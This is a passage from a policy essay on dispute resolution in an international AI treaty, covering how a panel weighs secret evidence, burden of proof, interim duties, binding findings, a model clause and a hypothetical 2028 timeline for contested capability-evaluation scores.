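The panel may need to see hacking tasks, successful attacks and model details that the developer wants to protect. It can follow the same steps as the sites' joint diagnosis and read full transcripts only as a last resort.

For now, a panel would have to rely on sealed machines, guards and people it trusts, though technology may eventually reduce that need. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses privacy-preserving computation, which lets a party check a result without seeing all the data behind it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, secure evaluations could also catch a developer that substitutes a weaker model. But MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

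Secrecy also makes a hearing less fair. If only the panel reads a transcript, the other side can't point out a mistake in it. Each side could choose a cleared expert from the standing list to read the secret material and argue on its behalf. The expert could not reveal the contents to that side's government. British and Canadian courts use "special advocates" in a similar way in some national security cases.

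If a party refuses to show the panel something the protocol requires it to keep, the panel should be allowed to assume that the material would have hurt that party's case. Otherwise, a party could win by withholding the evidence most damaging to it. Before making this assumption, the panel should offer a less intrusive check, because a government may have an honest reason for keeping its methods secret.

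### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposing views on the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and recommends tests clear enough to convince the public. He notes that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that their models are safe.

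When the parties to a score treaty choose the threshold and decision limits, they largely settle how certain the panel must be. A panel that demanded a different level of certainty would in effect move those limits. The panel should therefore use the limits in the annex and apply a standard of proof only to claims about how a site ran its test.

A side that alleges an ordinary fault only has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the fault happened and could have changed the score. If a site has lost the relevant records, the burden of proof should move to that site. An accusation that a party deliberately lowered a score still needs much stronger evidence.

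### What applies while the dispute is open

Existing duties should stay in force throughout the dispute, as they do during a retest. If the heaviest new duties took effect at once, a party could delay a competitor's product just by objecting. Any new duties imposed during the dispute should therefore be easy to reverse, and irreversible actions should wait until it is settled.

When two scores agree within tolerance, the duties that match their average can begin immediately. When they don't, the average may include a serious mistake, so the higher score should determine whether notification and tighter security are required, since these burden the developer relatively little. If the higher score would also trigger full restrictions, an unreleased model could stay inside the company, while one already on sale could remain available under tighter security. This could leave a dangerous model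 in use for several weeks, but it would prevent a single mistaken test from shutting down a service many customers depend on. In both cases, the developer shouldn't publish the weights until the dispute ends.

### Published reasons

The panel should publish its decision with the scores, the protocol edition, any faults it found and the reasons for each correction. It can put secret tasks and model details in a confidential annex. If the parties want to keep a notification private, the public version can omit the names of the developer and model.

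In June 2026 an American executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may need to review models and hide some of their methods, but argues that a proper process has published thresholds, fixed timelines and understandable outcomes. Without these, she argues, the process depends on relationships and often politics. American export controls have long combined public limits on things like the length of encryption keys with classified methods of assessment.

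The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that no one has specified which agency judges whether companies keep their new commitments, or what counts as breaking them. If a treaty panel had the same gaps, the losing government would have an easy reason to reject its decision.

### Binding findings or political review

The strongest reason to make the panel's findings binding is to prevent delay. If a council can reopen the score, the losing party has an incentive to keep arguing, and the model may be obsolete before the council decides. Agreeing on a tolerance in advance would also achieve little, because governments could ignore it whenever the result mattered.

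But governments may refuse to let three experts decide a question that affects their security. Finke considers a council of experts that would approve any relaxation of a treaty's limits. Governments might weigh the risks differently or be more or less cautious than the council, and they would see its power as a loss of sovereignty. He therefore recommends that a new organisation propose conditions for relaxing the limits and that states decide whether to accept them.

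Governments can also protect themselves by narrowing the treaty. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the category that needed intrusive verification. An AI treaty with binding findings might likewise leave out military models, which could be among the most dangerous. Even binding findings work only if states are willing to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

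A binding score is easier for states to accept than a binding judgement about catastrophic risk, because the panel would apply rules that the states had already approved. Finke also suggests giving experts narrower questions. But if duties follow automatically from the score, governments will see that a panel that decides the score also decides their duties.

The best compromise is probably to separate the score from the most serious consequence. The panel's finding on the score would bind everyone, as would the notification and tighter security that follow from it. Full restrictions would also begin automatically, but the council could suspend them by a two-thirds vote within ten working days, with neither side in the dispute voting. If the council couldn't agree, the restrictions would stand. The United States and China might still insist on a veto, and the treaty may have to give them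 one to get their signatures. If so, it should at least require them to use the veto openly and leave the panel's score unchanged, so that a government that rejects the consequence can't also claim that the measurement supports its decision.

### A model clause

The following clause combines these choices with the earlier rules on tolerance and retests. An annex would contain the numbers.

1. The host party's site and the inspectorate run the agreed test on the same frozen model and exchange scores on the same day. Within five working days, they exchange settings and task-by-task results and open their other records for checking.
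2. If the scores differ by no more than the tolerance and neither site has a fault, their average counts.
3. If that average is in the undecided zone, either side may request one test by the referee site within ten working days of the exchange of scores. The host party provides the frozen model within five working days of the request, and the referee reports within 30 more. The combined score of all three sites is final.
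4. If the scores differ by more than the tolerance, the two sites spend up to 30 working days looking for the cause together. A site with a fault repeats its test. If they find no fault, the referee site tests the model.
5. If the sides disagree about a fault or the meaning of the protocol, either may ask the panel within five working days. The panel publishes a binding answer within 20 working days.
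6. Duties follow the average from the day the sites exchange scores. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, they follow the higher score, but a model already on sale may stay on sale. The developer may not publish the weights during the dispute.
7. If the host party withholds the model or its records, its duties move up one step until it provides them. If the referee or panel is late through no fault of the host party, the average of the existing scores counts.
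8. The final score determines the duties, even if it is still in the undecided zone. The council may not change the score, but it may suspend full restrictions by a two-thirds vote within ten working days.

A rival could try to exploit Rule 7 by delaying the panel if the existing average suited it. The panel therefore needs a reserve member for each seat and the power to decide even if a party fails to attend.

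### The clause in the reference case

Suppose the sites exchange their scores on Monday, 6 March 2028. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | What happens | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The host party reports 57.0% and the inspectorate 62.0%. The gap is within the tolerance, but the 59.5% average is undecided. | Notification and tighter security begin. The developer may not publish the weights. |
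| 13 March | The sites exchange settings and results. Neither finds a fault. | No change |
| 20 March | The host party requests a referee test. The developer's notification is also due. | No change |
| 27 March | The host party gives the referee access to the frozen model. | No change |
| 8 May | The referee reports 63.4%, so the average of the three scores is 60.8%. | Notification and tighter security continue. Full restrictions don't apply. |

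The dispute takes nine weeks and never reaches the panel. The parties still don't know with 95% confidence which side of the threshold the model is on, but the developer knows its duties. Because the model's status didn't change, the host party pays for the referee's test.

The earlier variation, in which the host party scored 54.0%, takes longer. The gap exceeds the tolerance, so the inspectorate's 62.0% triggers notification and tighter security on 6 March. By 17 April, exchanging set-ups has shown that most of the gap comes from the host party's. The inspectorate says this set-up lacks a tool that the developer gives its customers and that the protocol requires. The host party reads the protocol differently, and the inspectorate takes the question to the panel on 24 April.

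On 22 May the panel agrees with the inspectorate. The host party would normally have to repeat its test, but it already scored 60.0% with the inspectorate's set-up during the exchange. If those were nine registered runs under official conditions, they can serve as the repeat. The two scores now agree within tolerance, and their average is in the undecided zone. Either side can request a referee test by 5 June, and the referee would have to report by 24 July.

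This dispute could therefore last 20 weeks, most of the life of a model that its developer replaces after six months. The duties remain in force throughout, but the host party could try to leave the treaty. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, while Scher and colleagues require 12 months. A state that gave four months' notice on 6 March would leave on 6 July, before the referee reported. The withdrawal article should therefore keep a state bound by any dispute that began before it left, at least through the final score and the duties that follow from it.
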